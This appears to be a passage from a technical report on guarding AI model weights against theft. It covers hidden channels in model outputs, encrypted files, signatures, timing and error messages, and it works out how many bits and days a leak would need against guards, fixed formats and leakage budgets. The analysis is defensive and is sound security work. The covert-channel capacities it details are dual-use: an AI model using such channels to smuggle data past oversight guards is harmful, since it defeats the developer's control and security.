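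Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden data could still get out. An operator could fake hardware failures and hide data by choosing when each answer breaks off, but with about 96 failures a day this would leak only about a kilobit a day, so a terabyte would take about 20 million years. The model's answers could carry much more. Even with recomputation, they leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 GPUs at full output. An operator who controlled all of that capacity could send out a terabyte in less than three days.

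They suggest closing this gap with exact recomputation or by having the device help write the answers. In the second approach, the cluster would send the device about 50 candidates for each token, and the device would add just enough noise to hide rounding differences before choosing one. They estimate this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token, but they have not tried it.

The device leaves the contents of messages to the treaty's rules, so data hidden in the last digits of run 412's losses would pass through. Inspectors would have to physically confirm that the cluster had no other connection. The design still needs testing on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation at about 39 megabits per second, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They note that other researchers have built active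 wardens that run at 100 gigabits per second.

### What makers claim for their guards

Owl Cyber Defense's *Hidden Threats in AI Data* advertises cross-domain systems that remove hidden data from audio and video. The company says the systems convert files to other encodings and apply "destructive filtering" without affecting the quality of the original. It gives no figures for how much hidden data remains.

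Wu and colleagues found that about 29,000 recoverable bits per picture survived fairly strong JPEG compression, so conversion alone may not be enough to remove hidden data. They didn't test Owl's products, and destructive filtering may remove far more. The claim about quality can only mean quality that people notice, because a filter that left every pixel unchanged would also leave all the data hidden in the pixels.

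A developer choosing a guard could run the same kind of exfiltration test on it as on a detector, and count how many bits per picture the testers recover with error correction. Smuggling the compressed model out in the example cluster's sample pictures would take 57 years at 100 bits per picture, but only about seven months at 10,000.

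## Encrypted, compressed and signed files

A guard can't round, redraw or paraphrase a file it can't read. Suppose a researcher encrypts a report on run 412 to keep it private in transit. The guard receives bytes with no visible structure. An attacker could encrypt a piece of the weights instead, and the file would look the same. The capacity of an encrypted file is therefore its whole length. One 10 GB encrypted archive can carry 10 GB of weights, and seven can carry the 62.5 GB compressed model.

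### Why encrypted files look alike

Cryptographers define secure encryption by means of a game. Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026), in *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning*, state it for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An adversary picks two messages of equal length. A challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the result, the ciphertext. The adversary then guesses which message is inside. The encryption is secure if every efficient adversary guesses right with probability at most

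1/2 + ε(λ)

where λ is a security parameter, which grows with the length of the key, and ε is a function that becomes negligible as λ grows.

A guard without the key can't tell an encrypted report from an equally long encrypted piece of the weights unless it breaks the encryption. Secure encryption doesn't have to hide a file's length, though, so the guard can still question a 10 GB file from a run whose report should take up 2 MB.

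Calderon and colleagues trained neural networks on a simpler version of the game, telling encrypted zeros from encrypted random messages. For most ciphers, the networks saw 500,000 examples of each kind. They did no better than chance on sound encryption, but they beat chance on RC4, an old cipher with a known bias, and on the standard cipher AES when the software reused values that should have been new each time. A detector like this might catch a thief who encrypts carelessly, but not one who uses a standard cipher correctly. Calderon and colleagues note that a cipher isn't proven secure just because the networks can't tell its ciphertexts apart, although their results agree with the theory.

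### Telling encrypted data from compressed data

Compressed files also look random, because a good compressor removes predictable patterns. A common test estimates the entropy of a file's bytes, which is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte for encrypted data. But *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) points out that ordinary Word documents, which are compressed archives of smaller files, often look just as random. A guard that blocked every high-entropy file would block many harmless documents.

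*Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2021) describes EnCoD, a neural network trained to distinguish compressed data from encrypted data. It classifies fragments of files because ransomware detectors and network monitors often have access to only part of a file. The table shows how often the network was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The middle column leaves out xz, a compression format that none of the paper's methods could reliably recognize in small fragments.

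| Fragment size | Encrypted or compressed, most formats | Encrypted or xz |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82% | 50% |
| 2 KB | Over 90% | 50% |
| 8 KB | 92% | 70% |

De Gaspari and colleagues suspect that any method based only on the frequency of byte values has a performance limit, and they advise against basing automated security decisions on any single test. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* cites another detector, by Kozachok and Spirin, that combined several tests and reached up to 97%. If the example cluster released 24,000 legitimate compressed files a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of them would raise 720 false alarms daily.

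Even a perfect detector of encryption would miss weights hidden in an ordinary compressed archive. Such an archive opens without a key, and the outbound guard has the whole file, so it can unpack the archive and inspect the contents instead of guessing from the file's statistics.

### Refusing, decrypting and repacking

The guard has four ways to handle files it can't read directly. The second column lists the NIST controls that require or support each one.

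| What the guard does | NIST control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses encrypted files | AC-4(4) | Researchers can't encrypt their own files |
| Inspects the readable file, then encrypts it on the way out | AC-4(4) | The guard sees all the research data |
| Holds the keys and decrypts files to inspect them | AC-4(4) | The guard's store of keys becomes a target |
| Unpacks archives and repacks them in one standard way | AC-4(5), (13) and (24) | Delay, and fewer permitted formats |

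NIST's AC-4(4) lets an organization choose among the first three methods or define its own, as long as encrypted data can't bypass the checks.

Refusal is the simplest policy, but someone will eventually ask for an exception. AC-4(10) lets privileged administrators turn filters off under conditions the organization sets, and a dishonest administrator could use that power to let an encrypted archive through. The developer can reduce this risk with another NIST control, AC-3(2), which requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive command. NIST suggests rotating these duties so that the same two people don't always work together.

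For a research cluster, the best choice is probably to have the guard encrypt files after inspecting them. This keeps the files private on the outside network, and it adds no capacity for hidden data if the guard chooses the keys and any random values itself. The guard has to read everything, but it already does that to apply its other filters.

If software inside the cluster encrypts a file, the guard needs the key before the file leaves. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a similar problem in monitoring arms treaties. With single-key encryption, the country hosting a monitoring device couldn't have the key in advance, because it could then forge messages. The host had to trust the other side until the key arrived, and Simmons thought this might be too risky for a very long message.

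Cankaya and colleagues accept a similar delay for links that stay encrypted inside a data center. The operator stores the keys so that inspectors can decrypt the traffic later. This can expose a treaty violation, but it would come too late to stop the theft of 10 GB of weights. Cankaya and colleagues also note that an operator who chooses the keys freely could hide a message in them.

The guard unpacks every layer of an archive, checks each file under the rules for its type and rejects anything still encrypted. It then builds a new archive with one compressor, fixed settings and a fixed file order, so an attacker cannot hide data by choosing between equivalent archives. The guard also needs a limit on unpacked size, since a tiny archive can expand until it fills a disk.

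### Hidden messages in random values

An attacker can hide data in an encrypted file where decryption won't reveal it. Encryption normally includes fresh random values, so that encrypting the same report twice gives different results. In one common mode of AES, each file starts with 128 random bits. The guard could decrypt such a file and find a genuine loss curve, but it couldn't tell whether those 128 bits were random or an encrypted piece of the weights. A million files a day could carry 16 MB this way.

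*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies software that an attacker has altered to leak secrets through ciphertexts that look normal to users. According to *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015), the 2014 paper showed that widely used internet protocols were vulnerable. It also found an almost undetectable attack on any symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, that relies on fresh randomness and keeps no record between messages. The 2014 paper's remedy is to replace the random values with a counter, so that each message in a sequence has only one valid ciphertext. A guard with the key can then repeat the encryption and compare every bit.

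This remedy assumes that the altered software still produces files that decrypt correctly. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering argue in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (2015) that the original analysis relies on a hidden assumption that restricts the attacker too much, and that weakening it even slightly makes a large difference. A guard can decrypt every file itself and block any that fail, so that it does not have to rely on the software to produce valid files.

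An attacker inside the cluster may also be able to steal the keys. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no symmetric encryption scheme can by itself withstand an attacker who both alters the software and steals the keys. This is another reason to encrypt at the guard, outside the attacker's control.

### The sensors in the missile silos

Simmons's prisoners' problem grew out of nuclear arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 that would have let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each report needed a digital signature, which is a number the sender computes with a private key so that others can verify who produced the message. The Soviet Union had to be able to verify the signatures, and the United States had to be unable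 to forge them.

Simmons discovered that the signatures could carry messages that nobody could detect, and he called this a subliminal channel. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains that a Soviet sensor able to secretly report the location of an occupied silo could help the Soviet Union plan a first strike. About 10 bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000.

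The cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh gives more detail in *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018). Trucks would have moved real and dummy missiles between launch sites so that the Soviets never knew where the real ones were. A sealed unit at each site would have contained sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The NSA accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system because, according to Simmons, it cost too much.

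Some details are uncertain. Schmeh relied on a chapter that Simmons wrote about 20 years later, with illustrations based on notes that Simmons himself no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX Peacekeeper.

Simmons explained the underlying idea with a 48-bit message followed by 16 fixed bits. The receiver accepts a message only if the fixed bits are correct after decryption, so a random forgery succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. If every message instead has two valid encrypted forms, the host country can decrypt either one and check its contents, but the sender's choice between them gives the receiver one extra bit. A random forgery is then twice as likely to succeed, at once in 32,768 attempts.

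Digital signatures made the hidden channel larger and removed this drawback. In the two schemes Simmons examined, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, one third protects against forgery, and the sender can use the last third for hidden data. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons presenting the work at a conference. The other, by ElGamal, became the basis for later standards.

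### How much a signature can carry

How much hidden data a signature can carry depends on whether the receiver has the signing key. Anderson and colleagues explain that in an ElGamal signature, a receiver with the key can recover the random value the signer used, so that whole value can be a hidden message. If the receiver doesn't have the key, the sender has to try different random values until the signature contains the right bits, which takes about a thousand tries for 10 bits and about a billion for 30.

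These figures fit Simmons's history, in which capacity grew from a couple of bits per signature to potentially a couple of hundred. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) gives a minimum length of 512 bits for signatures made with ECDSA, a common modern scheme, at a standard level of security. The random value behind such a signature is 256 bits long, so the signature can hide at most 256 bits. An attacker who had not shared the signing key in advance could leak it at 10 bits per signature, over 26 signatures.

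The table compares one encrypted archive a day with a million individually signed files a day. For the signed files, it includes only data hidden in the signatures, not data hidden in the files themselves. It does not account for any cap on total outflow.

| Released each day | Hidden data per day | Days to carry 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One 10 GB encrypted archive | 10 GB | 6.25 |
| A million signatures, 256 bits each | 32 MB | 1,953 |
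| A million signatures, 10 bits each | 1.25 MB | 50,000 |

The single archive carries about 300 times as much data as a million signatures at full capacity. A developer protecting weights should therefore deal with encrypted archives first, although one signature can carry a complete 256-bit encryption key.

### Taking the choice away from the signer

The simplest remedy is for the guard to remove the cluster's signature and sign the released file itself. This assumes only that the guard is trustworthy, which the developer has to assume anyway. The new signature proves that the guard released the file, but not which machine in the cluster produced it. The guard can keep the original signature in its own records to identify the machine.

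If the cluster's signature has to leave, the signer can calculate the random value from the file and the private key by a fixed rule. An honest signer then always produces the same signature for the same file, but a guard without the private key can't check that the signer followed the rule. Unique signatures, such as the 384-bit BLS signature, avoid this problem because each file has only one valid signature under a given public key, so ordinary verification is enough. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* (Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz) uses unique signatures to prevent the signatures from carrying hidden messages. The attacker must not be free to choose a new public key for each file, because the choice of key could itself carry hidden data.

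The signer and the guard could also produce the random value jointly, as in the Secure Gateway Device, provided the guard can check that the signer used it. At least one of them has to be honest, and both have to commit to their numbers in advance. Dodis and colleagues show that without this commitment, in a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, the party that sends its number last can keep trying numbers until the shared key starts with a chosen bit. The guard should also limit restarts, as with the seeds for a model's answers.

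### Reverse firewalls

A cryptographic reverse firewall is a machine between a possibly compromised computer and the outside world that alters the computer's messages so that they can't leak secrets. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz set three requirements. The firewall must not break the communication when the computer works properly. If someone has tampered with the computer, the firewall must preserve the security that an uncompromised computer would have provided. It must also resist exfiltration, meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the computer behind it is compromised.

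The firewall does this by re-randomizing messages. With suitable public-key encryption, it can turn a ciphertext into a fresh, random-looking ciphertext of the same message without decrypting it. This removes any data hidden in the original random values, and the recipient can still read the message.

The firewall needs no secret keys, so it can't reveal the contents of the messages if an attacker takes it over. A developer can put several firewalls in a row, perhaps from different suppliers, and the protection holds if at least one works correctly. Such a firewall would suit an arms inspector, or a developer that doesn't want its guard to read everything.

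Re-randomizing a large file is slow because it requires public-key operations on the entire contents. Ordinary software saves time by encrypting the file with a short symmetric key and using public-key encryption only for that key. Dodis and colleagues explain that this shortcut fails here because compromised software can choose a key the attacker already knows. Instead, they have the sender and recipient agree on a key through the firewalls. Their most secure version takes four rounds of messages but only a few public-key operations. The recipient has to send messages back, so it can't work across a data diode.

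The guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the compromised computer behaves. *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, explains that researchers typically assume it keeps the protocol working. Some of Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's designs don't need this assumption, but their model leaves out the timing of messages, which a real firewall would have to control separately.

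No reverse firewall can stop a sender from passing information to the recipient through content that the protocol lets the sender choose. If the intended recipient of run 412's loss file is the thief's accomplice, the firewall will re-randomize the encryption but deliver the altered digits intact. A guard that can read the file could round those digits, then encrypt and sign the result itself.

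## Fixed output formats and the limit they set on leakage

A guard that writes every outgoing file itself can also limit how many different files it can write. If it must report a run's loss as one of 256 values, an attacker can use that loss to send at most 256 different messages. The limit applies to every hiding method, including those that no detector can catch.

### Counting the possible outputs

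Suppose an attacker wants to send *n* random bits, and the guard can release any one of *N* different outputs. The receiver sees the output and guesses the secret. Each output has one best guess, so the receiver can make at most *N* different guesses. All 2^n secrets are equally likely, so the guess is right with probability at most

N / 2^n

A receiver who guessed an n-bit secret without seeing any output would be right with probability 1 / 2^n. If the format allows N possible outputs, seeing one multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most N, the same as learning log₂ N bits. A byte can take 256 values, so it carries at most 8 bits.

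This limit doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or computing power. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the receiver knows the key before the output arrives and still has only N outputs to distinguish. But N has to include every outcome the receiver can tell apart. A missing file counts as a possible output, and so does a file that arrives late, unless the guard controls the timing.

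The limits for separate releases add. If one release can take N₁ values and the next can take N₂, the receiver can see at most N₁ × N₂ combinations, so the combined limit is log₂ (N₁ × N₂) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂. This holds even if the attacker chooses the second release after seeing what happened to the first.

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about its secret inputs. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith measures a leak by how much the output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. He proves that if every secret is equally likely and the program always gives the same output for the same secret, the leak is exactly log₂ of the number of possible outputs.

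Several small releases can together leak less than the sum of their individual limits. Smith compares two ways of testing a secret number. Asking "Is it 500?" usually rules out only one number. Ten such questions, each about a different number, have 11 possible outcomes, or about 3.5 bits, because at most one answer can be yes. Asking "Is it more than 500?" can rule out half the numbers, and ten well-chosen questions have 1,024 outcomes, or 10 bits. An attacker would use the more efficient method, so a developer has to assume that the releases leak the full sum.

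A thief may not need every bit to be right, since further training can repair a damaged copy of a model. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a result that covers this case, the "miracle" theorem. The theorem allows any way of scoring a guess, such as partial credit for each correct layer of the model. Under every such scoring, the leak is at most the min-entropy capacity:

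C = log₂ Σ max P(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible outputs *y*, and each term is the highest probability of that output under any secret *x*. None of the N terms can exceed 1, so C is at most log₂ N. The limit therefore also holds if the attacker's software adds randomness to its outputs.

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a thesis on measuring information leaks in software, does so by counting a program's possible outputs. Counting them can be very hard for a large program, but it is easy for a guard that writes short records in a fixed format. The developer doesn't have to analyze the attacker's software.

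### A ten-byte record for each run

Suppose the guard in the example cluster releases ten values per run every minute and uses one byte for each:

| Value | What the guard can write |
|---|---|
| Training loss, averaged over the minute | 1.50 to 4.03 in steps of 0.01 |
| Loss on text kept out of training | The same |
| Size of the weight adjustments | 254 levels, each 5% above the last |
| Training steps completed in the minute | 0 to 253 |
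| Processors working | Whole percentages |
| Memory in use | Whole percentages |
| Log event | One of 254 fixed messages |
| Group of machines the event concerns | 1 to 254 |
| Next evaluation score on the schedule | 0 to 100% in half-point steps |
| A metric the researcher chose before the run | 254 levels set in advance |

Each byte also has one code for "missing" and one for "out of range". The percentages and scores don't use all the remaining codes, so the record can carry only about 77 bits. A budget that counts all 80 bits is slightly too cautious but simpler to check.

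The guard rounds each value and writes the bytes. Whether software in the cluster sends a loss as 2.35, 2.350 or 0.235 × 10¹, the guard writes the same byte. The guard identifies each run by its position in the file and takes the time from its own clock, so the file needs no names or timestamps. Every minute it releases one file of exactly 10,000 bytes, using the "missing" code for any run that has sent nothing.

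A new model that guesses at random among 128,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.8, far above the table's range for loss. The guard needs a coarser scale for the start of a run, and it should switch scales at a time set in advance. If software in the cluster could choose the scale, the choice would carry data.

The evaluation schedule allows up to 1,440 scores per run per day. Score steps of half a point are fine enough for a 1,000-question test, because chance alone typically shifts a score by about 1.6 points if the model gets half the questions right. Researchers can detect smaller differences by comparing two models question by question. A program inside the cluster can make that comparison and report the result as one of the scheduled scores.

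These rules are stricter than most formats designed to keep out malicious content. *AC-4(14) Security Or Privacy Policy Filter Constraints*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces NIST's control on fully enumerated formats, whose guidance suggests limiting file sizes and field lengths and allowing only letters and digits in text fields. A single 20-character field that follows this advice can carry 119 bits, more than the whole ten-byte record.

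### The leakage budget

If 1,000 runs each send out ten bytes a minute, the leakage budget is 14.4 MB a day. The table shows how long a thief who controlled every bit of that budget would need to steal the weights. The last column assumes that the guard also releases one 1 GB file each day, as an exception for some special purpose.

| Data to take | Fixed format only | With a 1 GB exception every day |
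|---|---|---|
| 10 GB (100-fold compression) | 1.9 years | 10 days |
| 62.5 GB (16-fold compression) | 12 years | 62 days |
| 1 TB (no compression) | 190 years | 2.7 years |

The exception is about 70 times as large as everything else the guard releases, so the fixed format hardly limits leakage once an exception is allowed. The exception might be a batch of sample pictures or a full log for an outside engineer, and each request could look reasonable. Even one such file a month would cut the time needed to leak 62.5 GB from 12 years to 3.6. The guard should therefore count exceptions against the same budget as routine reports and refuse them once it runs out.

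If the weights have to stay secret for three years, 14.4 MB a day adds up to 15.8 GB in that time. That is a quarter of the 62.5 GB model, but more than the 10 GB a thief would need if 100-fold compression worked. A developer who took that possibility seriously could release six values a minute instead of ten, for a three-year total of about 9.5 GB.

The budget also has to be shared among all the places that hold the same weights. Thiergart and colleagues allow a developer to have several Weight Enclaves at different facilities. If three enclaves hold the same model and each releases 14.4 MB a day, a thief with software in all three could take 62.5 GB in four years.

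### Maximum size and average entropy

The ten-byte record can carry up to 80 bits, but an honest record is more predictable. If each value had about 2 bits of entropy, like the rounded loss described earlier, the whole record would have about 20 bits. A thief who matched the statistics of honest records would need about 48 years to take 62.5 GB.

A security claim should not rely on the 48-year figure, because it assumes a detector that catches every departure from the honest statistics. The limit of 14.4 MB per day assumes only that the guard works correctly.

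Smith gives an example of how an average can mislead. Two programs each hold a random secret, here 64 bits long. Program A always prints the last nine bits. Program B prints the entire secret if its last three bits are zeros, and otherwise prints 1.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average leak, using ordinary entropy | 9 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Log₂ of the number of outputs | 9 bits | 61 bits |
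| Chance of guessing the secret afterward | 1 in 2^55 | 1 in 8 |

Measured by average leakage, program B looks slightly safer, although it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Counting the possible outputs shows this risk. Smith acknowledges that no single number can describe every threat. For example, his measure gives program B almost the same leakage as a program that always reveals all but the last three bits, and which is worse depends on how many guesses the observer gets.

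Crash reports could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose the software writes a report of up to 1 GB on one day in a thousand. The average is at most 1 MB a day, but an attacker can make the software crash every day. A developer can use averages to estimate how much room researchers need, but the guard then has to enforce a maximum.

### Warhead inspections and secure data centers

Arms inspectors have a similar problem when they check nuclear material. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* explains that an inspector may need to confirm that plutonium from a weapon matches a country's declaration even though the material's characteristics are classified. One solution is an information barrier, equipment that processes the sensitive measurements and shows the inspector only an unclassified result, such as a green or red light.

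If the light can show only two colors, each inspection reveals at most one bit. Inspecting 1,000 containers would reveal at most 125 bytes, however much the detectors measured. The two sides also have to limit what the inspector can ask. An inspector who could ask whether an item weighed more than an amount of their choice could narrow its weight to one part in 1,024 with ten questions, as in Smith's second test. An AI developer's guard should likewise count every yes-or-no answer it releases.

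*Information barriers and authentication* requires that inspection equipment release no classified information and convince the inspector that the result accurately reflects the measurement. Padilla writes in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* that the crux of the problem is building an electronic barrier that can do both. A fixed output format meets only the first requirement. It limits how much run 412's loss curve can leak, but an attacker can still send a false curve, which the developer can detect only by recomputing it.

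RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar restrictions to facilities that run trained models. It proposes a design with minimal features, strictly separated parts, one-way data diodes, and formally verified protocols between the parts, meaning protocols mathematically proved to meet their specifications. A guard that writes ten-byte records suits this design because its program can be very short and so easier to verify.

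RAND concludes that builders could construct such centers today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. A research cluster couldn't use fixed software throughout, but it could still use it for the guard.

### Compressing text to fit under a cap

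A ten-byte record is too small to hold a model's answers. If researchers need the text, the guard can compress it and cap the compressed size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested how far model-written text can be compressed. Its main experiments used two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus.

The paper's lossless method is arithmetic coding with a language model. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a 50% chance takes 1 bit and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The receiver decodes the text with an identical copy of the model.

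Mistral-7B, a general model, compressed real chats to 18% of their raw size. Adapters trained on particular topics reduced this to 9%, and computer code improved most, from 28% to 10%. Software that chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but it still compressed the chats to 10% overall because even the wrong adapters helped.

Shortening an answer reduces its size after compression. When Opus rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, their compressed size fell from 7.3% to 3.9% of the original uncompressed size. The rewritten solutions were about a quarter as long, but they were harder to compress per character because Opus had removed predictable phrases such as "Therefore".

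The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. Haiku drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers the questions, and Haiku revises its draft. Opus can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to leave the protected system, at one bit each.

The table applies these results to the example cluster's four million daily answers of 500 tokens each. At 17 bits per token, a day's answers have a raw size of 4.25 GB.

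| Method | Size per day | Time to carry 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 4.25 GB | 15 days |
| gzip, an ordinary compressor | 3.3 GB | 19 days |
| Mistral-7B | 765 MB | 82 days |
| Mistral-7B with the right adapter | 383 MB | 163 days |
| Brief rewrite | 166 MB | 377 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 5 MB | 34 years |

All but the first and last rows depend on average compression ratios from other kinds of text. A real cap would need some headroom for days when the text compresses badly, and an attacker could use that headroom too.

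Ten bits often weren't enough to correct Haiku's answers. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, the method corrected 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Opus could see the correct solutions while answering, so these figures may overstate how well the method would work on new problems. Asking 100 questions instead of ten improved the results only slightly and inconsistently.

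Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19% of its mistakes when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. In 31% of the successful corrections, every answer from Opus was "yes". Haiku sometimes failed because it verified each step of a solution that was wrong from the start. In other failures, mostly on programming problems, it asked about details such as error handling and missed the bug.

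Researchers who study a model's behavior can use only the lossless method. A brief rewrite has the same drawbacks as paraphrasing, and the ten-question method would give them Haiku's answer instead of the tested model's.

Lossless compression isn't fully reliable yet either. The sender's and receiver's models have to calculate identical probabilities, and a small rounding difference can garble everything decoded after it. The paper proposes restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but describes the general problem as unsolved. The guard could catch some of these errors by decoding each file on a second machine before releasing it.

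*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, an online post about the paper, estimates the minimum time needed to steal a 1 TB model from a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day. It would take one day without compression, about ten days with lossless compression, and about 20 days with brief rewrites. The question method would raise this to 250 days if it worked every time, but the post says the method is not ready for production. It also argues that in most sensitive settings a compression method must never fail undetected.

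### What researchers lose

Suppose run 412's loss goes out of range at night. The ten-byte record shows when it happened and perhaps an event code and a group of machines. To find the cause, an engineer may want all 1,000 of the run's metrics. At one byte per metric every ten seconds, an hour of full detail takes up 360 KB. Ten such hours a day, spread over the runs that had problems, would add 3.6 MB, or 25%, to the budget. The developer therefore has room for full detail on a few runs at a time, but not on all 1,000 runs.

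Engineers who need to read unrestricted logs have to do so on a screen inside the cluster's boundary, because a screen outside it could leak data too quickly. An ordinary high-definition display that refreshes 60 times a second receives about 370 MB of uncompressed picture data per second, so a recorder hidden at an outside screen could capture 62.5 GB in under three minutes. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the secure areas, so photographing the screen would be difficult, but working there is inconvenient.

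People read slowly, so letting researchers read the model's answers uses less of the budget than releasing all of its output would. Twenty researchers who each read 250 words a minute for two hours a day read about 800,000 tokens in total. Even uncompressed, at 17 bits per token, that is only 1.7 MB. The guard could release that much text and keep the other 99.96% of the day's answers inside the cluster. Programs that search all the answers for rare behavior would also have to run there.

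Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, needs far more data. Suppose a model has 100 layers and calculates 16,000 internal values per layer for every token, at two bytes each. Recording them takes 3.2 MB per token, so the daily budget would cover fewer than five tokens. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability tools inside the Weight Enclaves partly for this reason and partly because the tools need direct access to the weights.

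They suggest handling other large outputs similarly. Programs inside the enclave can combine results, extract only the necessary information, or remove the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, removing the reasoning cuts the outflow by a factor of 21. But researchers sometimes read the reasoning to find out why a model misbehaved, so some of it would have to stay available inside the enclave. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models on the outer network to carry out.

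Summaries can be very small. If an interpretability tool recognizes a million different patterns in a model's activity, naming one of them takes 20 bits, and a list of the 100 most active patterns takes 250 bytes. An attacker who took over the tool could replace the list with stolen weights, but only 250 bytes at a time. The greater risk is that the attacker sends a false summary to mislead the researchers.

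Moving the tools inside also slows research. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the Weight Enclaves, which run only tested and signed software. An engineer debugging a fault normally writes a series of small programs, using the result of each to decide what to try next. If testing and signing each program took even an hour, ten attempts would take more than a working day. The developer could shorten the wait by approving a general set of analysis tools in advance and letting researchers change their settings, but no such set will cover every unfamiliar fault.

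No one yet knows how small the necessary logs could be. A developer could find out by running the ten-byte records and the full logs side by side for a month before imposing the format. Engineers would work from the records, open the full logs only when they had to, and note what the records lacked each time. If they needed the full logs for 5% of faults, for example, the developer could use that rate to estimate how many people would have to work inside the boundary, and use the notes to decide which event codes or metrics to add.

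## Leaks through timing, order and choice

An attacker who can't change any of a loss file's contents may still be able to leak data by choosing when the file leaves, whether it goes before or after another file, or whether it leaves at all. Limits on file contents don't cover these choices. A choice among N possibilities that the receiver can tell apart carries up to log₂ N bits, the same as a field with N permitted values.

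Suppose the guard releases one file a day and software in the cluster picks the time. A receiver who notes the arrival time to the second can distinguish 86,400 possibilities, so the choice of time carries log₂ 86,400, or about 16.4 bits. If 100 distinct files leave in an order the attacker picks, the order carries log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. Choosing whether to send or withhold each of n files carries up to n bits.

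These amounts can't always be added together. An attacker who controls both the order of 100 files and which of them leave can send about 526 bits, not the sum of 625, because a file that never leaves has no place in the order.

The example cluster's fixed format allows 14.4 MB a day, or 115 million bits, so 16 or even 525 extra bits are negligible. Timing and order matter more when there are many small releases. Suppose the guard sent each run's ten-byte record separately, instead of combining 1,000 records into one file a minute:

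| What the attacker chooses | Bits per minute | Data per day | Share of 14.4 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records to withhold | 1,000 | 0.18 MB | 1% |
| The order of the records | 8,529 | 1.5 MB | 11% |
| Each record's release time, to the millisecond | 15,873 | 2.9 MB | 20% |
| Each record's release time, to the microsecond | 25,838 | 4.7 MB | 32% |

The rows overlap because exact release times also determine the order. With microsecond timing, the total limit would rise to about 19 MB a day, and a thief could take the 62.5 GB compressed model in 9 years instead of 12. Network delays would blur the timing for a distant receiver, but perhaps not for a compromised machine next to the guard.

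Error messages can also leak data. If the guard sends the outside network one of seven reasons when it rejects a file, each file has eight possible outcomes, including success. An attacker can then send 3 bits per file by choosing which error, if any, each file triggers. The guard can avoid this by recording the reasons only in a log that staff read inside the secure area.

### Fixed schedules, sorted batches and dummy records

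The guard already removes most of these choices by combining the ten-byte records into one file a minute. The file's release time and length never vary, and sorting the records by run number leaves only one possible order. The receiver can tell which records are dummies because they are filled with "missing" codes, but the budget already counts those codes.

The guard should stamp each record with its scheduled release time, because recording the arrival time to the microsecond would copy the attacker's timing into the file. It also has to release the file on time even if it hasn't finished checking every record. Otherwise an attacker could delay the release by submitting something slow to inspect. On a one-minute schedule, a record waits half a minute on average, which hardly matters for a loss curve.

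To limit leaks through errors, the developer can add a delay only when a program runs into certain errors, as described in a 1993 US government guide to covert channels (part of *The Rainbow Books*). Legitimate programs seldom run into these errors, so the delay barely slows them.

Suppose each run submits one file a minute, the receiver can see whether the guard accepted it, and the guard ignores a run for an hour after each error. The number of patterns the receiver could see over t minutes is

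N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 60)

because the last event was either a success, which took one minute, or an error, which took 60. N(t) grows roughly as 1.0515^t, so the capacity is log₂ 1.0515, or 0.0725 bits a minute. Each run could leak about 104 bits a day this way, down from 1,440. However, a run that keeps producing errors is often the one researchers most want to hear from.

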